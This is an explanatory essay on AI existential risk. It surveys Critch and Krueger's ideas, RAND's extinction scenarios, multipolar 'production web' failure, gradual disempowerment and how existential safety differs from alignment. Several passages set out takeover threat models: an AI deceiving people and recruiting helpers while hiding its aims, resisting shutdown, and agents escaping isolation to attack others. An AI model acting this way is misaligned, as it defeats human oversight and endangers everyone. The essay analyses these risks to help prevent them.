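The word does not seem to have become common, and writers still use the older vocabulary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides discussions of extinction into two main scenarios, one involving accidents and misuse and the other AI whose goals conflict with ours. It says one of them typically assumes AGI or even superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also discusses the danger in terms of superintelligence.

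The idea that intelligence is the wrong measure has lasted better than the term "prepotent AI". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a chapter on why intelligence alone is not enough, which contrasts intelligence with resources and coordination. Its conditions for an existential risk from autonomous AI are capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards.

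A list like this has a practical advantage over a single threshold. Critch and Krueger wanted a rigorous theory for recognising prepotence before deployment, because finding out afterwards would be too late. An evaluator without that theory can still check whether a system has access to a laboratory, or whether it can keep running after its operators try to shut it down. Deciding how much of each condition is too much is harder, and still requires asking whether people could stop what the system had started.

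## How AI below human level could contribute to an existential catastrophe

An AI system does not have to be prepotent to contribute to an existential catastrophe. A terrorist group might use one to design a weapon, thousands of ordinary systems might together push people out of power, or a false alarm from a single system might start a nuclear war. People, institutions and other technologies do much of the damage in these cases, so the AI might need far less ability than a person has. How much less is uncertain, and some well-known scenarios require more ability than they first appear to.

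### Capable tools in one dangerous field

A system could be better than any human at designing viruses and useless at everything else. RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on preventing nuclear war, examined in 2025 whether AI could use dangers of this kind to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

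Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing us, not whether it would try, and excluded any disaster that left enough survivors to rebuild the species. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people would be enough. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Leaving only 4,000 would require killing all but one person in every two million.

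A RAND team looked at whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, pandemics or deliberate heating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion on each.

| Scenario | Main obstacle to extinction | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too dispersed, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
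| Pandemic | Some communities would isolate themselves and survive | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, or to rule it out |
| Deliberate heating | Somebody would have to make powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale and hide it | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

According to Vermeer, none of these could happen by accident. An AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

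An AI that could recruit helpers, deceive governments and keep its own power supply running after society collapsed would not be a narrow tool, but people using a narrow tool could supply some of the abilities it lacked. A terrorist group might already want to cause human extinction and be able to recruit and hide, so it might need AI only for scientific expertise. The group would still need laboratories and a way to reach isolated survivors, and software that only designs viruses would not help with either. How much the tool adds to the risk therefore depends on whether a lack of expertise is what holds such groups back, and RAND's scenarios are not enough to settle that.

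The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argues that killing everyone is the wrong test, because conquerors seldom need to do so to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that took control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

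This is a fair criticism of RAND's general scepticism, but it barely strengthens the case against narrow tools, because ruling a conquered population takes political and military skill that a virus-design program doesn't have. The Dutch example also shows that control can be temporary. Germany lost the Netherlands five years later because it still had powerful enemies.

RAND's test is stricter than Critch's definition, which also covers outcomes comparable to extinction. A pandemic that left 800,000 scattered survivors would not meet RAND's test, but it could be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered. RAND warns that a small surviving population might die out in the next natural disaster. Its conclusion about nuclear war therefore leaves open whether AI could help to cause an existential catastrophe through such a war.

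The evidence for this path is a set of reasoned scenarios. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, which makes any estimate deeply uncertain. Vermeer is sceptical of numerical forecasts for policy and recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. All three would help whether the attacker was an AI, a person with an AI tool or a person without one.

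### Many systems and no single culprit

Competition between organisations that all use AI could also cause a catastrophe that none of them wants. Critch described several versions of this in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A "multipolar" world has several powerful groups rather than one.

In the main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. It works so well that managers let it do nearly all their jobs, and companies that automate less lose business. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that can operate without anyone outside it. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, but people are content at first because goods are plentiful and cheap.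 By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too essential to people's basic needs to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

Critch then varies the story but keeps the same ending. In one variation, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but the countries with the loosest rules attract the most business, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch calls the competition behind this ending a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it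 doesn't matter who walks in front.

Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system, or one company, may not be enough, because another would take over its part. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against the marginalisation of humans, reducing competitive pressure, and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

It isn't clear why the story would end so badly if each company's software did what its owners wanted. Shareholders need breathable air, so software that served them faithfully would protect it, or at least warn the board. Critch says the companies' true objectives are opaque products of their training. That makes the disaster look like an ordinary case of AI with the wrong goals.

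Competition could still cause owners to lose control in a similar way, even if the software always follows instructions. Suppose every board starts by reviewing its AI's important decisions once a week. Reviews are slow, and a company that drops them wins contracts from the rest, so one board after another tells its software to act without approval. Each board would prefer that all companies kept the reviews, but a company that kept them alone would lose business.

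Critch's stories explain how people might lose control better than they explain why people would die. Protecting the air and water would probably cost only a small part of a fully automated economy's output, and systems capable of running such an economy should also be able to negotiate an agreement to pay for it. Extinction would require negotiations to fail even when almost everybody stood to gain from them. Countries do sometimes fail in this way, but the stories don't show how likely such a failure is.

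Suppose hundreds of AI agents in one developer's test got around the barriers between them and attacked another company together. This would show that agents can get around efforts to isolate them, but it would provide little evidence about whether competing companies would give up control of an economy. As in Critch's stories, stopping any one agent would probably make little difference. But a single developer might be able to shut down the whole group, while the production web has many owners who compete with each other. The harm to one company would also fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

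#### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a more general explanation of how people might lose control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. If AI takes over the work people do, the systems lose much of their incentive to serve human interests, and voting and striking also become less effective.

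In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore depend on people both as workers and as customers. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have little reason to sell to them unless governments redistributed the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so good wages would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

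Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded mostly by income such as oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Even a dictator currently needs human police officers, who can refuse orders in a way that automated police would not.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas can spread, but an ideology that destroys the communities holding it has usually died out with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, an ideology could survive however much it harmed people.

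Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy part of society could be relied on to correct the others. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, they argue that the burden would shift to the state. Citizens whose taxes once funded the government would depend on it for money, just as it needed them less. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence elections and public opinion.

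Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than ever but have little power within modern states. People can disagree about how bad relative disempowerment would be, but absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, for instance if machines outbid people for land and energy.

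Gradual disempowerment would still involve AI close to human level or beyond it. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to happen because machines become more competitive than people in almost all the roles that society depends on, including companionship. No single system has to do everything. One might run factories and another draft laws, but together they would match or surpass people across most of life. The same applies to the production web, which eventually replaces managers, engineers and factory workers.

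The argument therefore only partly supports the claim that AI below human level could cause an existential catastrophe. Weaker AI might begin to erode human influence. If machines did a third of all work, governments would depend somewhat less on workers, and companies might already have handed over decisions that would be hard to take back. But people would still do the other two-thirds of the work, and could stop doing it. Losing influence permanently seems to require machines that can replace nearly everyone.

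#### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which AI causes an abrupt disaster, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms add up. In her accumulative scenario, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI makes manipulation, cyberattacks and surveillance more common. Trust erodes, economies become less stable, and people lose rights. Each problem makes society less able to deal with the others, until a chain of events leads to irreversible collapse.

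*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes such risks as smaller disruptions that weaken society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". This weakening can greatly reduce a society's chance of long-term survival. For example, if a society faces one major shock every decade and has a 99% chance of surviving each, it has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. If accumulated damage cuts its chance of surviving each shock to 90%, its chance of surviving the century falls to about 35%.

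Kasirzadeh's scenario needs less capable AI than gradual disempowerment does, because a program can spread false news or help to steal passwords without being able to run a government. Her scenario ends with society collapsing, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which the economy might boom while people matter less and less to it. The weak point in Kasirzadeh's scenario is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have long suffered from propaganda, crime and recessions and have usually recovered, so anyone defending the scenario has to explain why AI would prevent recovery.

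Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both scenarios are too deterministic because their feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening and react, as customers do when they hear that a bank is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Just as such a rumour can ruin a sound bank, people's beliefs about AI could change the outcome as much as its capabilities. Jedlička also cites the military historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door, saying that somebody has to open it and people still have to decide whether to walk through.

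This criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice the problem and work together to stop it. They argue that people might fail because companies and states that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't. But most of the mechanisms they describe reduce human control, and they say little about how much resistance would be enough to counter them. For example, workers who expect to lose their jobs can organise while employers still need them.

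However, resistance does not necessarily make the future safer. Jedlička thinks the prospect of powerful AI could cause sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives, and that writers on gradual scenarios underestimate the chance of major conflict. A political movement that stopped companies from replacing workers would make gradual disempowerment less likely, but so might a war over AI, at a terrible cost.

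Better measurements would help settle some of this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends monitoring to what extent humans still make up the groups with the power to settle decisions. It also recommends that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people, which means keeping staff who know how to make them. For now, the case rests mainly on historical comparisons and on economic reasoning about machines that don't yet exist.

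### AI that makes other dangers worse

AI could also raise the probability of an existential catastrophe from another source. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that effects of AI that researchers have already documented could magnify such risks. They focus on how AI changes the balance of power and the information people rely on, and their argument does not assume AGI.

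Nuclear war is the clearest example. The RAND study describes how a government might use AI in decisions about launching weapons, how false messages or sensor data might convince leaders that they had to strike, and how an AI might gain unauthorized access to nuclear systems. In their summary of the chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke list six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. The chapter also discusses swarms of autonomous weapons and what might discourage countries from using them.

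None of this requires a generally intelligent system. A program too limited to tell a flock of birds from a missile could contribute to a war. But the world would also need to be in a crisis already, officers would have to believe the program, and leaders would have to order a strike. Even then, RAND thinks some people would survive, so the war would become an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered.

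Suppose there is a 10% chance of a large nuclear war this century and a 5% chance that humanity would never recover from one. The existential risk from nuclear war is then 0.5%. If AI raises the chance of war to 15%, the existential risk rises to 0.75%. If AI also raises the chance of never recovering to 10%, perhaps because people have forgotten how to run farms and power stations without it, the existential risk reaches 1.5%. AI would then have tripled the risk, even though it could not kill everyone on its own.

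These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Governments have good reason to keep the details of their nuclear systems secret, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much those systems rely on AI. The mechanisms need less speculation than those in the production web, since nuclear weapons exist and people already make mistakes with computers. The greatest uncertainties are whether the additional risk is large and whether the war would do permanent damage.

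AI may also reduce some of these dangers. Critch and Krueger point out that safe and powerful AI could help automate precautions against other existential risks. A program might detect an epidemic early or identify a false missile warning. AI's net effect on nuclear risk therefore depends on both the wars it helps to cause and the wars it prevents.

### When AI technology poses the risk

Critch's definition concerns risks that AI technology poses, but it sets no minimum for how much AI has to contribute. In the ARCHES example, where system A builds a deadly system B, both systems are AI technology. But if A designs a virus or gives a false warning of an attack, something other than AI kills people, and whether the disaster belongs to AI existential safety depends on what A contributed.

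AI poses the risk under a loose standard if it makes the catastrophe more likely, and under a strict standard only if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. Some of the cases above meet only the loose standard.

| Catastrophe | Loose standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI design software to make a virus that kills everyone | Yes, if the software improved their chances | Only if they would have failed without the software |
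| The production web makes the Earth unlivable | Yes | Yes for AI technology as a whole, no for any one replaceable system |
| A false AI warning contributes to a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers | Yes | Only if the crisis would otherwise have ended peacefully |

Critch wrote about AI technology rather than individual AI systems, and the production web shows why this matters. If another company would have replaced any that dropped out, each company can truthfully claim that humanity would have died out even without its help. By the strict standard, no single system is responsible for the extinction, even though it would not have happened without AI. A test that examined systems one at a time would therefore miss the danger.

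The strict standard works less well for the nuclear war. Suppose that 10 of 100 similar crises would lead to war without AI, and 15 would with it. If AI never prevents a war, it causes five. But the chance that AI made the difference in any particular war is only one in three, so an investigator who looked at each war separately would always conclude that AI probably hadn't caused it, and would count none of the five.

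A standard that counts any contribution to an existential catastrophe is too broad, because AI existential safety would then have to include most of computing. For example, software that helps an army order boots might make a war very slightly more likely, and so might a film-recommendation program that affects a general's mood.

It seems best to ask how much AI adds to the probability of the catastrophe, and to give small additions little weight. This suits a definition meant for preventing risks, because people have to act before they can know which war AI would cause. In the nuclear example, AI raises the existential risk from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the risk from AI is the additional percentage point, and the original 0.5% comes from nuclear weapons alone. The boot-ordering software also adds to the risk, but too little to warrant attention.

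Such contributions need not add up to the total risk. Removing AI would eliminate one percentage point of the nuclear risk, and removing nuclear weapons would eliminate all 1.5 points. These reductions sum to 2.5 points, more than the original risk, because either change would prevent some of the same wars. This overlap would make it hard to divide up the blame, but it helps with prevention because there is more than one way to avoid the same disaster.

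Critch and Krueger's classification of risks can help us decide who should act, which we could not do from a figure for AI's contribution, even an agreed one. Five of their nine types are ways in which people might release a prepotent system that humanity can't survive. Developers might fail to coordinate with each other, fail to recognise that the system is prepotent, fail to recognise that it is misaligned, release it involuntarily, or release it on purpose. The other four are hazardous social conditions: unsafe races to develop AI, the economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and damage to people's ability to discuss existential safety.

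The production web involves at least two of those social conditions, a race and economic displacement, and a careful developer acting alone could do little about either. The terrorist's virus fits the classification badly. Its makers release it on purpose, but the people who developed the software may not have known about the virus, and the software counts as prepotent only if the word is interpreted loosely. The nuclear war doesn't fit any of the nine types. A developer might have tested the warning software thoroughly and told the buyer how often it was wrong, and the people best placed to prevent the war would be the officials who decided how far to trust it.

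## How existential safety differs from AI safety, alignment and AI ethics

Existential safety has to mean more than building machines that do what their makers and buyers want, because a careful developer can sell warning software that works exactly as promised and still contribute to a nuclear war. In 2020, many people who wrote about AI used "existential safety", "AI safety" and "AI alignment" almost interchangeably. Critch thought this was a mistake, at least for choosing technical research, and his post defines each term separately, along with AI ethics and AI governance.

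### Safety, alignment, ethics and governance

In Critch's usage, AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size. It covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligences.

AI alignment means getting an AI system to do, or at least try to do, what a person or institution wants. Critch calls trying "intent alignment" and succeeding "impact alignment". A program that tries to order the medicine a doctor wants, but misreads the name, has intent alignment without impact alignment. Critch traces this use of the word to a 2002 paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, which, as far as he knew, was not about extinction. Some people use "alignment" for the much larger aim of making AI technology as a whole fit human values. Critch would rather call that aim something like "civilizational alignment".

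AI ethics concerns the principles that AI developers and systems should follow. Critch complains that discussions of ethics often get stuck on the cases people disagree about. AI governance means identifying and enforcing norms for developers and systems, so people who work on it focus more on norms that most of them can accept.

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Safety covers whether the program might leak customers' data. Alignment covers whether it approves the people the bank wants to approve, so a program that discriminates could be perfectly aligned if the bank wanted to discriminate. Ethics covers whether the program should consider an applicant's neighbourhood, and governance covers who checks that banks follow the rules.

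### A special case of safety

Critch calls existential safety a special case of AI safety, since avoiding existential risk is one way of avoiding risk, but he objects to using one term for the other. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he explained that "AI safety" became respectable among computer scientists around 2015 and 2016, when it was still hard to talk about bad outcomes at all. People worried about extinction began using it as a euphemism, and some ended up saying that the navigation of self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", which confused everyone else.

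Critch expected "AI safety" to stop working as a euphemism for existential safety as more people took up ordinary safety research. He also thought that existential safety deserved its own attention, separate from problems like car crashes, and that "AI safety" was more useful as a broad cause that people with different worries could support together. Commenting on Critch's post, Paul Christiano strongly agreed that the terms should be kept separate, though he found "AI existential safety forum" a bit of a mouthful.

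Existential safety is a special case of safety in its goal, but the work may look quite different. Critch pointed out in the interview that safety usually means preventing sudden, local events such as a crash. Humanity might instead destroy itself over many years through the combined actions of companies and governments. People usually use the word "ethics" for principles that stop many parties from harming each other, so he thinks existential safety has to draw on both safety and ethics.

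If a new braking system cuts fatal car accidents by nine-tenths, engineers can also study the remaining tenth to improve the next model, but nobody could study human extinction after it happened.

### When every system obeys its owner

Alignment and existential safety are different goals. A program that writes bad limericks when its owner wants good ones is misaligned but doesn't endanger humanity, while one that follows a terrorist's instructions to help design a virus is aligned and might be very dangerous. Critch was more worried about a third case, in which the owners have ordinary aims and their machines serve them well.

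Critch's example in the interview is pollution. Alice drives to work to arrive on time. The harm from her exhaust outweighs her benefit, but it falls on everybody, and her own share is tiny. Economists call such harms externalities. Critch thinks existential risk is most likely to come from externalities between AI systems with different designers and owners.

Suppose 100 companies each have an AI system that runs their factories and does exactly what the owner wants. A new manufacturing process would earn a company $10 million a year, but would also release a gas that does $50 million of damage, spread evenly among the 100 owners. Each owner bears only $0.5 million of the damage from their own factory, so an obedient system recommends the process, for a net gain of $9.5 million. If all 100 companies adopt it, each earns $10 million and suffers $50 million of damage, so every owner is $40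 million worse off than if none had adopted it.

Suppose the gas also thins the ozone layer, and crops fail worldwide if more than 60 factories release it. An owner who expects 80 other companies to use the process cannot save the crops by holding back. Even if every system explained this accurately to its owner, and every owner wished for a ban, the crops would still fail. Making the systems more obedient would not help, because they already follow their owners' instructions.

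The owners could agree on a ban, and something similar has happened before. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol against them only 14 years later, in 1987. Critch and Krueger cite this as a reason to hope that people could also coordinate their use of powerful AI without special technical help.

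They contrast it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems belonging to competing investors contributed to one of the most dramatic events in stock market history. They also mention the First World War, when generals had machine guns and poison gas but had not yet worked out tactics to suit them. In the earlier example, people had 14 years to negotiate, but the flash crash was over within the hour. If AI systems interact that quickly in areas where the damage is permanent, people may have to agree on the rules beforehand.

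### Delegation and the multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger organised ARCHES around delegation, in which people give AI systems responsibility for a task. They preferred the term to "alignment" because it is easier to apply when there are several people or several systems. They label each case by the number of people first, then the number of systems.

| Type of delegation | Who delegates to what | Example |
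|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person to one AI system | A novelist has a program edit her book |
| Single/multi | One person to several systems | A farmer uses a fleet of drones |
| Multi/single | Several people to one system | A town council shares a planning program |
| Multi/multi | Several people to several systems | Investors' trading programs deal with each other |

Alignment in the usual sense is single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system. An institution can count as one person if it is organised enough for the system to treat it as one.

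The meaning of alignment is much less clear in the last row of the table. It could mean that each trading program is aligned with its own investor, or that the whole market is aligned with all of them. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes an interview in which Critch imagines an economy full of AI where some people quickly get rich while others quickly get poor. Whether the AI is aligned depends on whom you ask. He thinks that debate is important, but that people can ask whether AI led to human extinction without settling the debate.

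Critch and Krueger think successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what to do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when the other two fail, for example by shutting the system down. All three can become harder as the number of people and AI systems grows. A farmer can switch off her own drones, but nobody owns the internet, and there is no easy and legitimate way to shut it down.

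The multiplicity thesis says that single/single delegation is unlikely to remain single for long. Soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will have reasons to want a share in it or a system like it. Critch and Krueger describe four ways this could happen:

- outsiders demand a share of control because the system is so powerful
- its creators fall out over how to use it, perhaps because they had never expected to succeed
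- the creators sell copies
- rival research groups see what the system can do and build their own

Critch added in the interview that alignment research may bring this day closer. A company can't sell a powerful system if nobody can get it to do what they want. Once alignment works, the company releases the system, and society has no time left to prepare for many such systems at once. ARCHES therefore recommends working on multi/multi delegation before it becomes urgent. To suggest how unsettling the change could be, Critch and Krueger imagine that half of humanity can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase rapidly.

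The thesis is about incentives, so it doesn't rule out a developer keeping the only powerful system and using it to run the world. Critch considered such a plan, in which someone builds a superintelligence, aligns it and asks it how to organise society. He called the plan mathematically valid but did not expect it to work out that way, because political tensions would rise as institutions got closer to having such a machine. Each institution would also have a reason to race the others to make the machine serve its own values.

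### Whether alignment research helps

ARCHES calls alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into human society, but Critch writes in a blog post that contributions to alignment are generally unhelpful to existential safety. The two statements are compatible if companies will solve alignment anyway. Critch thinks they will, because customers pay for products that do what they want. In that case, an extra alignment researcher mainly brings AI systems to market sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties.

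He saw two ways alignment might still help, but disliked both. People could use it as a metaphor for fitting AI technology to humanity's survival, but the metaphor leaves out the interactions that worried him most. Or they could use aligned AI to govern the world and make it safer, which he considered close to taking over the world.

Christiano objected, in the comments on Critch's post, that this leaves out the most obvious benefit of alignment. If developers can control what their AI systems try to do, there is less chance that systems far more competent than people will try to do things nobody wants. The AI researcher Daniel Filan made much the same point, and concluded that if the usual arguments about misaligned AI are right, alignment is necessary but not sufficient for existential safety.

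Christiano also doubted that having many aligned systems would require a wholly new solution. Companies and governments already combine the wishes of many people, and they could use aligned AI to do it better. AI systems could also help people negotiate and draft agreements, which would not amount to taking over the world. In the ozone example, the owners could tell their systems to find a ban that all 100 would accept and check that everyone complied.

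Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power does not automatically make society healthier. If each owner's system is very capable but nobody else can tell what it is doing, people may fight over whether it is fair. He wanted outsiders to be able to see how systems work and whom they benefit, so that the systems fit into society from the start. He thought problems of this sort were more likely to cause existential failure than individual systems with the wrong objectives.

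This is a reasonable answer, but it partly depends on what the owners want. Even if all the owners wanted a ban, they would need systems that outsiders can check, because inspectors can't enforce a ban if they can't see inside the factories. Owners who are content to let the crops fail would not build such systems, however good the technology was.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished aligning one system with one user from aligning all AI systems with society. If both kinds of alignment lag behind AI's capabilities, the future contains almost nothing of value. If only alignment with society lags behind, a small group might gain absolute power, or rival groups might go to war. Which problem deserves more work depends on how hard each is, how much of it people would solve anyway, and how bad life would be for those outside the ruling group. Kosoy was not convinced that alignment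 with society should come first.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what companies will do without outside help. The commenter Nisan feared that they would release systems aligned just well enough to pass an internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits. Rohin Shah, who was more optimistic, had put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra, partly because companies have strong reasons to prevent such a failure. He was also more optimistic than Critch about governance, so he did not share Critch's ranking of the two problems.

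Critch seems right that alignment is not enough, as the ozone example illustrates, but his claim that more work on alignment is generally unhelpful is much weaker. Companies have since sold chatbots that sometimes invent facts or ignore instructions, so a product can evidently make money long before anyone has solved alignment. This makes Nisan's fear look more plausible than Critch's assumption that market demand will force companies to solve alignment properly.

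### A million operations

Small risks also add up when people use AI very often. Critch lists several kinds of event that might happen at least a million times, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system, or an AI system building another or interacting with one made by somebody else. He also includes each hour in which AI has more control over the Earth than humans do. A million such hours is about 114 years.

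Suppose we want none of a million operations to cause human extinction. If each is safe with probability *p*, and the operations are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is *p* multiplied by itself a million times. To be just 55% confident that all are safe, we need

*p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.55, so *p* ≈ 0.9999994

That is 99.99994% confidence in each operation, or about a six-in-ten-million chance of disaster. If confidence in each is slightly lower, at 99.9999%, the chance that all million are safe falls to 37%.

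Critch does not state the assumption that operations are independent, meaning that one operation's failure makes another's no more or less likely. (The multiplication also works without this assumption if each figure is our confidence that an operation is safe given that all the earlier ones were.) Real operations often have a common cause of failure, because millions of them may use the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that gives each operation a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and that without the flaw it never fails. Each operation is then 99.99% safe. If the operations were independent, a million of them would be practically certain to include a disaster. Because they all use the same model, there is a 90% chance that all of them are safe, which is the chance that the model does not have the flaw.

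At the other extreme, if no two operations could ever fail together, we would need 99.999955% confidence in each, slightly more than Critch calculated. Independence is therefore close to the most demanding case. His figure is too strict for many copies of one well-tested system, but more reasonable for a million different systems run by different operators.

Critch makes a similar calculation for harms that accumulate, such as pollution. To keep a million operations from causing 100 units of destruction, he says, each may cause at most 0.00001 units on average. The correct limit is ten times higher, 0.0001 units, since a million times 0.00001 is only 10. This limit holds whether or not the operations are independent.

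Most operations are nowhere near these limits. A program that corrects the spelling in a letter has almost no chance of ending humanity, even if it does so a million times. The calculation matters for the minority of operations that could start something irreversible, such as releasing a new AI system that can copy itself.

For those, testing can give only limited reassurance. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation will be safe a million times when it has been safe a thousand times under controlled conditions that are now changing. Even if conditions stayed the same, Laplace's rule, which Critch and Krueger used to estimate the risk of natural extinction, would give only about a 0.1% chance that the next million operations were all safe. Reaching 55% would take around 1.2 million safe trials. The rule initially assumes that all failure rates are equally likely, which is far too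 pessimistic for most software, but it is hard to do much better without some understanding of why a system is safe.

Christiano pointed out that Critch was describing the basic goal of research on reliability in unfamiliar conditions, an area Critch had rated only 1 out of 10. Critch defended the rating by assuming that companies release a product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so better research brings the release date forward but does not make the product more reliable. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. For example, a company might release a system when its reliability and speed scores add up to 150. If research raised reliability from 70 to 80, the company could release the system with a speed of 70 instead of 80, making it slower but more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so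 much in practice that he treats it as roughly the only factor.

### Present-day problems and existential safety

Critch and Krueger judged that the AI systems of their time were too limited to pose existential risks.

The second is that solving present safety problems could help with existential safety. Critch compares keeping a car on the road with keeping humanity in existence, since both mean staying within certain limits while conditions change. A method that works for cars might also work for more powerful systems, but if it failed for them, its earlier success would have given people a false sense of security. Critch and Krueger therefore treat finding out which methods will carry over as a research problem in itself.

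The third claim concerns issues such as fairness, accountability and transparency, which people do not usually call safety problems. An unfair loan program doesn't injure anybody, but similar failures in a system that governed a large part of the economy could threaten everyone. Critch and Krueger compare such systems to human institutions, which can endanger the public if nobody governs them ethically.

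In his post, Critch explains how research on these problems might help even before AI becomes so powerful. When the public demands that AI be fair, or that it not lead to human extinction, companies can reply that this is technically impossible. If researchers have already found a way to meet the demand, that excuse is harder to believe and lawmakers are more likely to act. Critch thinks finding such solutions in advance is the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety.

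Two commenters were less sure. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, wrote that such companies must already document how they develop and test their products, and that a regulator can keep a product off the market if the records are inadequate. Governments could require the same of companies that build powerful AI, and would not have to wait for new research. Filan warned that some demands for accountability are bad. Large companies may influence regulators to be lenient with them and strict with new competitors, which does little to help humanity survive.

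The first of the three claims is now the most out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports part of it. In February 2026, the report concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, although they were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. But it also noted that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

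Being unable to rule out such help falls far short of showing that a model could cause extinction, because an attacker would need more than expertise. But if existential safety includes cases in which AI makes another danger worse, one can no longer confidently say that deployed systems pose no existential risk. The systems available when the report came out seemed unable to cause an existential catastrophe alone, but nobody knew how much they added to other risks, and newer models need a new assessment.

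### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think concern about extinction makes present problems harder to solve. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), an editorial in *Nature*, argues that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. If AI seems all-powerful, according to the editorial, countries compete to develop it and become less willing to regulate the industry. Executives and technologists also dominate the discussion, which leaves out people whom AI already harms, for instance through biased decisions or faulty surveillance.

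This argument holds even if extinction is possible, because politicians have limited time and newspapers limited space, so attention to a real danger could still crowd out attention to others. Defenders of existential safety can reply that the same measures often help with both existential risks and other harms. If a rule let outsiders inspect AI systems, they might find bias in a loan program as well as dangerous abilities in a more powerful system.

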